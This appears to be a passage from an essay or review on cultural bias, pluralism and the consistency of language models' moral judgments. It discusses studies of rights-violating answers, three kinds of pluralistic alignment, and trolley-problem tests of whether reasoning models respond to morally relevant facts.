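Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violate human rights. For example, BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

The trade-off is weaker than that summary suggests. The 2 to 4 points are the gap between these models and GPT-4. Qwen breached the Universal Declaration only 0.1 points more often than GPT-3.5, the most Western model, and BLOOM 1.7 points more often. BLOOM breached rights less often than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best on every document, but it was also one of the three judges, and its better training may explain its lead just as well as its values do.

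Some of the breaches are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM generated the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. The judges counted this as a breach, although it describes a violation of rights without approving of it.

The survey answers show the dilemma more clearly than the comparison of models does. In New Zealand, 91 percent of respondents said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A model that matched opinion in each country would have to reproduce that difference. Human rights give developers a reason not to, and that reason doesn't rest only on Western opinion, since the regional charters also protect equality and dignity.

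But rights leave many questions open. The son violates nobody's rights whether he takes the job abroad or stays, so this argument doesn't support a pull toward autonomy in his case. The study also didn't compare answers with and without reasoning.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether a default does harm also depends on what kind of variety a model should offer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds, which would treat the son's question differently:

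- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so it would make the case for going and the case for staying. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.)
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests, such as that of a tradition that puts duty to parents first.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 percent of that population would stay, so would 60 percent of the model's responses.

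A default harms distributional pluralism most directly, because one answer displaces the others. A model can remain steerable if users can override the default, though Dierking and colleagues showed that one-sided training can damage steerability. Overton pluralism depends on the whole response, so a model that always recommends taking the job can still explain why someone might stay. Reasoning might even help by raising more considerations, provided the model includes them in the response the user reads.

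Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that alignment training harms distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers with national survey responses, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. After this training, the distance for Google's Gemma 7B rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan. Gemma's answers moved away from both countries' responses by about the same amount. This fits a narrowing of its answers better than a WEIRD shift, which would have moved them closer to the US responses.

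Less distributional pluralism is clearly a loss when a model stands in for survey respondents, but less clearly so when it gives advice, because matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Also, if reflection improves moral judgment, a reflective answer will sometimes have to differ from the popular one.

Losing Overton pluralism is harder to defend in advice, since users can't weigh an option that nobody mentions. But it is difficult to decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

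Most experiments on moral verdicts can't measure this kind of pluralism because they require a single choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a suggestion that longer conversational responses typically include a few perspectives already. Developers can also train for pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches a single small model to present several perspectives.

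### Tests that separate the two readings

If reasoning corrects a model's answers, they should follow the morally relevant facts more closely. If it only strengthens a default, they should stay the same even when those facts change. Four tests could help to distinguish between these possibilities:

- Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. The answer should stay the same.
- Change something relevant, such as whether the harm saves anyone. The answer should change when the balance of reasons does.
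- Give the model a strong argument and a weak one against its answer. The strong one should have more effect.
- Compare models that learned from different text and different raters. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between similar models.

The first two tests have to be used together, because a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score on the first. Some models may fail even simpler checks. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether models reason consistently across ethical schools of thought and found contradiction rates from near zero to 78 percent.

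Himmelreich's trolley results allow a rough trial of the first two tests. On the switch case, o3-mini and o3 pass the first test because they mostly answered yes whatever the wording, but either a sound judgment or a rigid default would produce this result. On the footbridge case, both models fail it. Even with refusals excluded, o3's share of yes answers ranges from 8 to 61 percent across the four wordings, which is too unstable for either a considered judgment or a fixed default.

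On the second test, o3-mini, o3 and GPT-4o all respond to the change from pulling a lever to pushing a person. With the scene described in full, yes answers fell from 100 to 71 percent for o3-mini, from 94 to 43 percent for o3 and from 100 to 0 percent for GPT-4o. Whether GPT-4o's larger drop counts in its favour depends on the moral theory. A Kantian thinks it matters that the push uses a person as a means, while Greene thinks the difference comes from a feeling we shouldn't trust here. This pair of cases therefore can't settle whether the reasoning models have corrected an error or lost a moral distinction.

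A better test would use changes that both sides consider relevant. If pushing the stranger would save nobody, a utilitarian and a Kantian would both refuse. If the five people were on the side track and the one person on the main track, neither would pull the lever. A model that still answered yes in either case would be following a default. Running these versions on one model with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning makes it more responsive to the facts or only more consistent. Himmelreich's comparison of different models can't show this.

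People who see the pull as a loss can still object to the choice of test cases. Changing a stranger to the agent's brother matters greatly in many moral traditions but not to a strict utilitarian, so any decision about which changes are relevant favors some moral views over others. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people in several societies which changes matter before testing any model. Some philosophers already use the public's judgments about cases in a similar way, because those judgments don't depend on the philosophers' own principles.

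A model could also pass every test and still narrow public debate, since the tests measure the quality of its answers, not how many people rely on them. Those who see the pull as a correction can reply that this is no reason to prefer a worse answer, and that the model can present other reasonable answers alongside the best-supported one.
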